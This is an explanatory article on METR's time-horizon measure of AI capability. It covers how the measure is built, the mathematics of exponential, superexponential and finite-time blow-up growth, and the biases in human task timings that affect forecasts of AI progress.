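# Faster-than-exponential growth in AI capability measures, and the difficulty scales behind them

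## How the time horizon measures AI capability

The time horizon measures AI capability in units of human working time. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon of the most capable systems had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, which is exponential growth. Forecasters disagree about whether the horizon could grow faster than that, and whether it could then reach infinity at a finite date. The answer depends partly on AI development itself and partly on the scale used to measure difficulty, because the same sequence of AI systems can trace an exponential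 curve on one scale and a differently shaped curve on another.

### Why a percentage score cannot show exponential growth

Most AI benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) report the share of items that a system gets right, which cannot exceed 100%. A score of 5% that doubles every year reaches 80% after four years and then cannot double again, however much the systems improve. The curve flattens because the test contains no harder items, and readers cannot tell from the score alone whether AI progress has really slowed. The bottom of the scale has a similar problem, since two systems that fail every item both score zero even if one came much closer to solving them.

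Researchers usually respond by building a harder benchmark, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example of how this limits forecasting: a chart of speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have helped someone guess the scores of 2015, but not foresee that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. No one had built a single test easy enough for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to score some points and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025.

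METR rated every task by how long it takes people to complete. This puts tasks from quite different benchmarks on one scale, which has no upper limit because a longer task can always be described. Any actual set of tasks, however, only extends as far as its longest task, and this has since become a practical problem.

### Timing people and testing AI agents

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. They wrote 66 of them, all single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, so that the suite could measure models from before 2023. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks lasting from one minute to 30 hours. The remaining seven came from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning, each with a fixed length of eight hours. A program can score every task.

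The paper gives example tasks and the time each takes a person. Picking out the shell script from a list of four file names takes three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute, and finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with the conversion rules inferred from example files, takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors takes eight hours.

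This scale is based on how long tasks take professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation's running record of results, they generally work with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and try to finish as quickly as they can. The original study drew on more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, an average on a logarithmic scale. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the geometric mean is one hour. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks for which they had no timed attempts.

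This average excludes failed human attempts, and on the longer tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failures raises the estimated horizons by 28 to 47%, although doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

Next, AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent here is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. In the original study, the researchers ran each agent about eight times on each task and counted each run as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, they set the threshold for success at the human level. On HCAST, this was the target score that the human participants were also trying to reach, and on RE-Bench, it was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

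### From success rates to a single number

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. In the original data, the logarithm of human time accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in success rates. METR summarises this decline for each agent with a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. A regression finds the values of h and β that best fit the agent's record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so p = σ(0) = 1/2.

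Suppose a hypothetical agent has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.86, using natural logarithms. For a 30-minute task, log 120 − log 30 = log 4, or about 1.39. Multiplying by 0.86 gives 1.19, and σ(1.19) is about 0.77, so the agent should succeed 77% of the time. For an eight-hour task, the difference is −log 4, and the predicted success rate is 23%. The formula can also be written as p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β, so each doubling of task length multiplies the agent's odds of success by the same factor, here about 0.55.

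The same curve gives the 80% time horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. The logistic function equals 0.8 when its input is about 1.39, so the made-up agent reaches 80% where log h − log t = 1.39/0.86, or about 1.61. Its 80% horizon is therefore 24 minutes, one-fifth of its 50% horizon.

Real models look much like this. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, with nearly the same doubling time. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope β, so if β stays roughly constant across models, a stricter success level lowers the whole trend without changing its shape. The made-up agent's 99% horizon would be 34 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and the results would be sensitive to any broken task.

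### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. It always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is therefore a useful but clearly incomplete guide to whether an agent can do it.

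METR also restricts what counts as one task. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them and finish in an hour. The measure is meant for long tasks like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous attempts. The horizon applies to the kinds of work in the suite, mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons were different lengths.

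The time horizon is therefore based on human-relative difficulty, which is difficulty defined by human performance, such as the time people need or the share of people who succeed. Intrinsic difficulty is defined without human performance, for example from a task's structure or the computation it needs. METR's method resembles item response theory, a family of statistical models from psychological testing that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together from which test-takers solved which items. It differs in that METR takes difficulty from the human times rather than estimating it from the agents' results.

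This choice assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so that going from one minute to two adds as much difficulty as going from one hour to two. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The relationship was close to linear over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

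### Horizons so far

GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

That interval is wide because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence to limit the estimate from above. To locate the point where an agent's success rate crosses 50%, the regression needs both tasks that the agent mostly solves and tasks that it mostly fails. METR had already enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in a revision called Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But it had measured human times for only five of those 31 and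 relied on estimates for the others. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, on 8 May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of results on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Adding longer tasks allows METR to measure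 longer time horizons, but it cannot make human time a good guide to AI capability on work that cannot be scored automatically.

### The vocabulary of growth

METR plots each model's time horizon against its release date, usually with a logarithmic axis for the horizon. Equal distances on this axis represent equal ratios, so one minute is as far from ten minutes as ten minutes is from a hundred. If a horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months, it reaches 4 hours after one year, 16 after two and 64 after three. These points form a steepening curve on an ordinary axis, but a straight line on a logarithmic axis, because each year adds the same height. The slope of the line depends only on the doubling time.

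A steep curve on an ordinary chart is therefore no evidence of anything faster than exponential growth, since every exponential looks like that eventually. The evidence would be a line that bends upwards on the logarithmic chart. Four terms describe the possibilities:

- Exponential growth has a constant proportional rate, so the doubling time stays the same.
- Superexponential growth has a proportional rate that keeps rising, so doubling times shrink, for example from six months to five and then to four.
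- Subexponential growth has a proportional rate that keeps falling, so doubling times lengthen.
- Finite-time blow-up, also called a singularity, is growth in which a measure passes every finite value before some fixed date.

Subexponential growth doesn't have to level off. A horizon that gained one hour every month would rise without limit, but each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. Going from one hour to two would take one month, from two hours to four would take two months, and from four hours to eight would take four months. On METR's logarithmic chart, the line would keep rising but become steadily less steep.

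A blow-up in the time horizon would mean that, by a definite date, AI systems succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length. This would require doubling times to shrink, and to do so quickly enough.

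## When faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity

The equation that growth follows determines whether doubling times shrink quickly enough for it to reach infinity in a finite time, and one simple equation covers the best-known cases.

### Growth that depends on the current level

Let A stand for the measure, such as a time horizon in hours, and suppose that its growth depends only on its current level:

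dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the amount A gains per unit of time. The positive constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly growth responds to the current level of A. Doubling A doubles the gain if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(r−1). As A grows, this rate falls if r is below 1 (subexponential growth), stays constant if r equals 1 (exponential) and rises if r is above 1 (superexponential).

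To find A at any date, collect the A terms on one side, as A^(−r) dA = k dt, and integrate both sides. With A₀ as the level at time zero, every r except 1 gives:

A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) + (1−r)kt

When r is below 1, the right side rises linearly with time and A stays finite at every date. Setting r = 0 gives a straight line, A = A₀ + kt, and r = 1/2 gives a quadratic curve. Even at r = 0.999, A grows roughly like t^1000, which any exponential eventually overtakes.

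When r equals 1, the formula reduces to 1 = 1, which doesn't determine A. Integrating dA/A = k dt directly gives A = A₀e^(kt). This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time of (ln 2)/k, where ln is the natural logarithm.

When r is above 1, the factor (1 − r) is negative, so the right side falls at a steady pace until it hits zero. The left side is now 1 divided by a positive power of A, which can shrink to zero only if A grows beyond every limit. This happens at the date:

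t* = 1/((r−1)kA₀^(r−1))

Before that date, A equals a constant divided by (t* − t)^(1/(r−1)), which is hyperbolic growth.

With r = 2, k = 0.5, a starting horizon of one hour and time in years, the horizon initially grows at a rate of 50% a year. After t years it is A = 1/(1 − 0.5t) hours, which reaches infinity at two years. The horizon reaches two hours after 12 months, four hours after 18 months, eight hours after 21 months and 16 hours after 22.5 months, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An exponential with the same starting level and initial growth rate would reach only 2.7 hours after two years. Lowering r to 1.1 postpones infinity to year 20, but the horizon still reaches it in finite time for any r above 1.

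A computer can miss the blow-up entirely, because a numerical method will return a result even where the equation has no solution (*Blow up in finite time*, 2024). Suppose a spreadsheet works through the r = 2 example in six-month steps, adding half the current yearly rate of gain at each step. It shows a horizon of 3.7 hours at year two and 7.0 hours six months later. Both numbers look reasonable, but the exact solution has passed every finite value by year two.

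### A test that works for any growth rule

Growth might not follow a power of A at all. A more general equation is dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any rule that gives a positive growth rate at every level. The time needed for a small gain dA is then dA/f(A), just as the time for a short stretch of road is its length divided by the speed. Adding up these times over the whole climb from A₀ to infinity gives:

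t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, the measure reaches infinity at exactly that date. If the integral grows without limit, the measure still passes every level eventually, but it is finite at every date. This is called Osgood's test, and it doesn't require solving the equation first.

The test agrees with the earlier results. For f = 0.5A², the integral of 2/A² from one hour to infinity is 2, matching the two years found above. For exponential growth, f = kA, the time to reach a level A is ln(A/A₀)/k. Each doubling of A adds ln 2/k to this time, so it grows without limit as A increases.

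### Faster than exponential, with no infinity

Under the power-law equation, every superexponential curve blows up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, shows that this is a peculiarity of power laws. Its main counterexample is:

dA/dt = kA ln A

The proportional growth rate is k ln A, which climbs without limit as A rises, so growth is superexponential. To solve the equation, let u = ln A. The rate at which u increases is the proportional growth rate of A, so du/dt = ku. The logarithm of A therefore grows exponentially, and A itself is an exponential of an exponential:

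A = A₀^(e^(kt))

This is double-exponential growth. The starting level must be above 1, because otherwise ln A is not positive and A does not grow. Osgood's test confirms that A does not reach infinity in finite time, because the integral of 1/(A ln A) is ln(ln A), which rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit.

Suppose the horizon starts at two hours and its logarithm doubles every year. It reaches 4 hours after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three and 65,536 after four. The horizon doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. After ten years the horizon in hours is a number with 309 digits, which is unrealistic but finite. On METR's logarithmic chart, the line would bend upwards ever more steeply without becoming vertical.

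Small changes to f can restore the blow-up. If the growth rule is kA(ln A)², then u = ln A follows du/dt = ku², which is the r = 2 equation again, and u reaches infinity at a finite date. The rule kA ln A ln(ln A) gives a triple exponential with no blow-up.

Among smooth equations like these, only a narrow range produces faster-than-exponential growth without a blow-up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests one way this could happen. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another, then A grows at the rate kA ln A. Slightly diminishing returns could push growth out of this range. According to the paper, however, superexponential growth without a blow-up is much more likely once a model includes the time that each round of AI research takes.

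A measure whose monthly growth rate rises by a fixed amount each month also stays finite at every date, though many people would take this pattern for the start of an explosion. If the measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, it follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is a 1,300-fold increase in the first year.

### Adding up the doubling times

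Forecasters usually describe the time horizon by its doubling time, and the same condition applies. A measure that keeps growing reaches infinity in finite time if the infinite sum of its successive doubling times is finite.

If each doubling of a capability measure takes 10% less time than the last, and the first takes D, the total time is S = D + 0.9D + 0.81D + .... Everything after the first term equals 0.9 times the whole sum, so S = D + 0.9S, which gives S = 10D. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into ten times the length of the first. If the first takes six months, the measure reaches infinity after five years. The AI Futures model uses a comparable ratio, called the doubling-difficulty factor, for research effort.

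This is the power law in another form. Under dA/dt = kA^r, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last, so a 10% reduction corresponds to an r of about 1.15, and a 50% reduction to r = 2. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts a case of this kind that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. If AI systems made computers faster, each doubling in computer speed would halve the time needed for the next. If the first doubling took two years, speed would reach infinity after four.

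Suppose instead that the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long, and the nth takes 1/n as long. The total time is D(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...), the harmonic series multiplied by D. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, and so do the four terms from 1/5 to 1/8, the eight terms after those, and so on. Each group adds more than D/2, so the total time grows without limit and the measure doesn't reach infinity at any finite date. The doubling times of a double exponential shrink in nearly this way.

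The table shows how many months the doublings take if the first lasts six months.

| Doublings | Total increase | Constant doubling time | Each 10% shorter than the last | The nth takes 1/n of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 30 | 24.6 | 13.7 |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 60 | 39.1 | 17.6 |
| 20 | about 1 million-fold | 120 | 52.7 | 21.6 |
| 50 | about 10^15-fold | 300 | 59.7 | 27.0 |
| All | no limit | never | 60 | never |

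The harmonic case is well ahead in every row except the last. By month 60 it has completed more than 12,000 doublings, and the curve with the blow-up overtakes it only in the final instant before that date. A blow-up is therefore a poor measure of how fast AI capabilities will rise over any practical range. The date when AI systems will handle month-long projects depends on how long the next few doublings take, and hardly at all on whether the infinite sum converges.

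If doubling times shrink towards a floor above zero, the measure can't reach infinity in a finite time. For example, if every doubling took at least a week, a year could contain at most about 52 of them.

### Why a finite stretch of data cannot settle the matter

The harmonic series is close to the boundary between sums that converge and sums that don't. If the nth doubling takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first, the sum converges, and with a first doubling of six months, growth reaches infinity after about 50 years. Yet the tenth doubling takes 17.8 days, compared with 18.3 days in the harmonic case. No measurement of AI capability could detect a difference of half a day, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone covers nearly four doublings.

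Perfect measurements wouldn't solve the problem either, because the blow-up condition concerns the whole curve up to infinity and data cover only part of it. Suppose the horizon follows dA/dt = 0.5A² up to 1,000 hours and dA/dt = 500A from then on. Both rules give the same growth rate at 1,000 hours, so the curve passes smoothly from one to the other. Until then, the data match the two-year blow-up exactly. Afterwards, the horizon doubles about every 12 hours, but this growth is exponential, so there is no blow-up. A measure that has grown exponentially up to now could also accelerate later and blow up.

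Researchers can estimate r from data by checking how much faster a measure grows at higher levels. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats an estimate above 1 as limited evidence for a blow-up, because the estimate covers a limited range of A. To predict a date from such an estimate, a forecaster has to assume that the same equation still holds at levels nobody has observed. The case for a blow-up depends on whether there is a good reason for that assumption.

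### An earlier use: population and the world economy

In 1960, long before anyone measured AI time horizons, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population over about 2,000 years. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the equation was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, but population began to fall behind it around 1993 as birth rates declined. The data used to fit the curve had given no sign of this change.

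Not all later models of the same history implied a blow-up. As Roodman (2020) recounts in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the demographer Ronald Lee published a model in 1988 in which a larger population advances technology faster. Lee's equations produce double exponentials, which never blow up. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer kept the basic idea but used a more standard equation for economic production, which made a blow-up possible again.

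Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built his own model of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. It adds depreciation and randomness to the power law:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + random shocks

Here Y is output, s corresponds to k, and 1 + B corresponds to r. The term δY, with δ negative, represents depreciation, the steady loss of productive capacity. The shocks occur at every instant and grow with the size of the economy, so an epidemic or an early invention can shift the later course of history. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which makes r about 1.55. Without depreciation and shocks, each doubling of output would take about 32% less time than the one before.

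Each run of the model produces a different possible history. Roodman's less technical *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) shows 20 of them, all starting from estimated output in 10,000 BCE. One blows up by 3000 BCE, while others still have not by 5000 CE. When Roodman started the simulations from actual output in 2019, the median blow-up year was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The chance of no blow-up was about 1 in 10^69, although he had hoped that randomness would make a blow-up possible without making it inevitable.

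Neither those odds nor the 16-year range accounts for uncertainty about the form of the equation. With data going back a million years, the median moves to 2041 if the model uses figures at ten-year intervals after 1950, or to 2060 if it uses annual figures.

The model also failed to predict two large changes in the pace of growth. Roodman repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given date and compared its predictions with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, while all four observations since 1990 were low relative to them. By a rough calculation, the model's forecast from 2019 starts with growth well above the recent rate. Without shocks or depreciation, a hyperbola with this exponent grows at a rate of 1/(0.55 × the years left before it reaches infinity), so a blow-up 28 years after 2019 implies initial growth of about 6.5% a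 year. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year.

### What modellers mean by an infinity

Roodman, who did not expect an infinite economy, interprets the infinity as a sign that the model becomes inaccurate outside a certain range because something it leaves out starts to matter. He cites Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

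Roodman's model omits the time that innovations take to spread. Its equation represents progress as infinitely many tiny steps, each of which instantly affects the whole world. With steps of any fixed length, output would become enormous but remain finite. The model also leaves out the limits of natural resources and how people would respond to such rapid change. When Roodman added depletable resources to a related model, growth accelerated as before, but then resources ran down and output collapsed.

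*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes a similar view of models of AI progress, and suggests that probably no one in the field expects the infinity to happen. An exponential can describe the early part of an S-shaped curve well, even though it eventually fails. A hyperbola can do the same, and because it climbs so steeply, it may cover a large rise in capability in a short time. In the r = 2 example, the equation might fail a week before the blow-up date, but by then the horizon would have grown from one hour to 104 hours. The equation can't hold past the blow-up date, but that date doesn't show how much earlier it will fail or what will happen afterwards.

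This reading is harder to apply to the time horizon, which would be infinite if an AI's success rate stayed at 50% or more however long the task. That wouldn't require an infinite amount of anything. Similarly, the mean time between failures, a measure engineers use, is infinite for a machine that never fails. So physical limits that rule out an infinite economy don't automatically rule out an infinite time horizon.

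## What human working time captures about difficulty

A task can take people hours because it has many steps or because one step is hard. METR's scale records the hours in both cases, so what a very long or infinite time horizon would mean depends on what makes the tasks long.

### Many easy steps or one hard one

Two of METR's example tasks show how length and difficulty can rise together. Picking out the shell script from four file names is a single step that takes three seconds for anyone who knows that shell scripts usually end in ".sh". Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours, because a programmer has to read the existing code, find the slow parts, rewrite them for graphics processors, check that the results haven't changed and fix whatever has broken. Some of this also needs specialist knowledge, and a programmer without it might never finish.

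Answering 9,600 file-name questions at three seconds each would take eight hours, but METR wouldn't count them as one task. Some long tasks also consist entirely of easy steps, but people can't divide them among themselves because each step uses the result of the one before, as in a long calculation by hand. A geometry problem might take just as long because it depends on one idea that few people think of quickly.

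An AI system could find the 500-line calculation much harder than the geometry problem, or the reverse. If it gets each line right 99.9% of the time, it finishes the calculation without a mistake about 61% of the time, and halving its error rate raises this to 78%. Greater reliability doesn't help with the geometry problem if the system never has the idea it needs. A time horizon can therefore grow because AI systems make fewer slips or because they can take harder steps, and the number doesn't show which.

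*The "Length" of "Horizons"* (2025), an essay critical of METR's measure, argues that tasks can be difficult in ways that have no common unit. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to get through the Northwest Passage. If time measured difficulty, Amundsen's achievement would be three-fifths as hard as Shannon's. Digging a canal across Mexico single-handedly would take enormous energy, factoring a trillion-digit number would take enormous computation, and neither resembles persuading a hostile leader to end a war. A reader replied that METR's trend is an empirical regularity, which people can use to make predictions without a theory of why it holds. If so, the trend's value depends on how good the human times are and how closely AI failures follow them.

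### Where the human times come from

An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor moves METR's trend line up or down but doesn't affect the doubling time. An error that varies with task length makes the line steeper or flatter, or bends it, which matters far more for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues give an example based on o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. If its true horizon were half as long, AI systems would reach a one-month horizon about 0.6 years later than expected. If the doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years.

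The same paper shows an error that varies with task length. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, annotators estimated how long an engineer would need for each problem. METR had people attempt four problems in the "under 15 minutes" category, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two problems in the "1 to 4 hours" category took two to three hours each, as expected. Because the estimates were too short mainly for the easy problems, weaker models got horizons that were much too low. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and over six minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had a slightly longer horizon on SWE-bench Verified. The horizon appeared to double every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

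METR's own times have several known biases, one of which comes from averaging only the successful attempts. METR paid its contractors bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, which made it worthwhile to guess or give up early and move on to another task. Some contractors also failed because they lacked the right expertise or perhaps got bored. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures partly because reasons like these don't apply to AI agents. But leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially the longest ones, where often fewer than half of attempts succeed. This understates the horizons of the best models and probably the pace of growth.

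The type of average matters less. In a January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, METR estimated that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher than the geometric means it uses.

Reading instructions inflates the times for short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on 5- to 15-minute tasks, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may partly explain why Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The inflated times would make weaker models' horizons look too long, and so make growth look slower than it was.

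The contractors also know little about the project they are working on. METR compared them with the maintainers on its own staff, using a handful of real issues from one of its code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One error took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81. AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. For example, a maintainer needed less than five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, but the models failed in all 30 runs. METR therefore advises readers to treat a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Its horizons are too long if they are read as an experienced employee's working time, although its benchmark tasks need less background knowledge than these issues did.

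People also differ in skill. The contractors are probably better than the average software engineer, but slower than top engineers at AI companies. ErnestScribbler calculated that a consistent error as large as the typical spread between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. This wouldn't affect the doubling time unless the error varied with task length, which it might if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. Hard tasks would then look shorter than they are, and growth would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

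Faster-than-exponential growth would show up in the longest tasks, but their times are the least certain because most are METR's estimates. The direction of any error is unknown. Estimates that are too long would inflate recent models' horizons and make growth seem to accelerate when it hasn't, while estimates that are too short could hide a real acceleration. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has raised this problem about the apparent acceleration in 2025.

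The choice of tasks matters too. When METR (2026) added 73 tasks to the suite, removed 15 and revised 53, the doubling time of the time horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the AI systems had not changed. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty.

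### How closely AI failures follow human time

Human time explains most of the variation in average success rates, but success rates still differ a great deal among tasks of the same length. Kwa and colleagues compared each model's success on each task with the rate that its time horizon predicts. The differences had an average correlation of 0.38 between models, whereas chance differences would be uncorrelated. Models therefore tend to do better or worse than predicted on the same tasks, which means these tasks share something that human time doesn't capture. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that ignoring the variation among tasks of the same length makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long.

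Tasks that take people equally long may differ in difficulty for AI agents because of what METR calls messiness. METR checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 features of real work that might make tasks harder for AI agents, such as a changing environment, mistakes that can't be undone or no way to check an answer. Each additional feature lowered success by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. The tasks had an average of 3.2 features and a maximum of eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

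Messiness didn't seem to slow progress. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. This suggests that the doubling time holds for the messier tasks too, but even those were much tidier than most research.

A change that makes a task take people longer can also make it easier for an AI system, as a small METR experiment shows. METR took a task that involves finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files meaningless names and removed the instruction about which report to look in. The average human time, which METR uses as its scale of difficulty, rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the instructions, which differed slightly from the name of the report, and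 then guessed when it found nothing. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely.

In 2026, an analyst looked more systematically for what human time leaves out by having GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, grade each HCAST and RE-Bench task on about 25 yes-or-no properties. GPT-5.4 worked inside each task's environment with the same tools an agent would have. The properties included whether an agent can check its own score with little effort, whether the task resembles common training material, whether a team could finish it much faster than one person, and whether it requires new ideas. The analyst then compared the grades with how much better or worse four recent models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) did than their horizons predicted.

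The analyst had chosen three properties in advance as the most promising. Two combined several grades. One of these covered tasks that an agent can solve by steadily improving its score with known methods, or that are too simple to need this. The other covered tasks that need no new ideas and let the agent check its progress. All three properties had small effects with large uncertainty, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected. Among the wider set of properties, only one had the expected effect. Models did better on tasks that they could solve by combining known approaches, but this result only just held, and on only one of three statistical measures.

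This is weak evidence that human time captures everything important. All the tasks are software problems that a program can score, so the properties may vary too little to show an effect. GPT-5.4's grades and the human times could also be wrong. The analyst still believes AI agents are much stronger at some kinds of task than others, but concluded that simple, measurable properties don't easily describe the pattern.

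### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the measure to nine existing benchmarks. Only overall scores were available for most of them, which isn't enough to estimate both a horizon and how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The researchers therefore assumed that success fell as sharply as on METR's own tasks. They also had to estimate many of the human times. One of them, Thomas Kwa, timed himself on problems from one mathematics benchmark, and for another he drew on his experience of taking the exam it was based on.

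Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and METR's software tasks, with doubling times of two to six months. On tasks done through a computer's graphical interface, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured differently, was improving more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. No domain showed clearly subexponential growth. METR warned that individual results were noisy and that benchmarks tend to cover work that AI systems are relatively good at.

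The gap in computer use has little to do with task length. In one of the two benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined. Clicking accurately takes a person no effort, but it was hard for the models, and they had to do it throughout each task.

Human time doesn't measure difficulty well in every domain, and neither do some similar quantities, such as video length and pay. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes, and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolated from these figures, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR did not treat this as a time horizon, because a question about a long video needn't take more steps to answer, and a person can skip through the footage. METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 video questions labelled with the length of footage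 needed to answer them, and again found almost no relationship with success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, o1's success was not clearly related to how much a job paid, and METR doesn't know why.

These cases show how a time horizon can become very long without much improvement in AI. If an agent succeeds at two-thirds of one-hour tasks, p/(1 − p) is 2 in the formula p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. With the typical slope of 0.86, its 50% horizon is 2 hours 14 minutes. If success hardly depends on human time and the slope is 0.1, the same success rate gives a horizon of 1,024 hours. As the slope approaches zero, the horizon grows without limit. METR found a similar pattern on a benchmark of difficult science questions, where the best models did almost as well on questions that take people a long time as on quick ones. It left such results out of its main analysis. A sudden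 rise in the time horizon could therefore mean that AI systems have improved, or that human time no longer separates easy tasks from hard ones for them.

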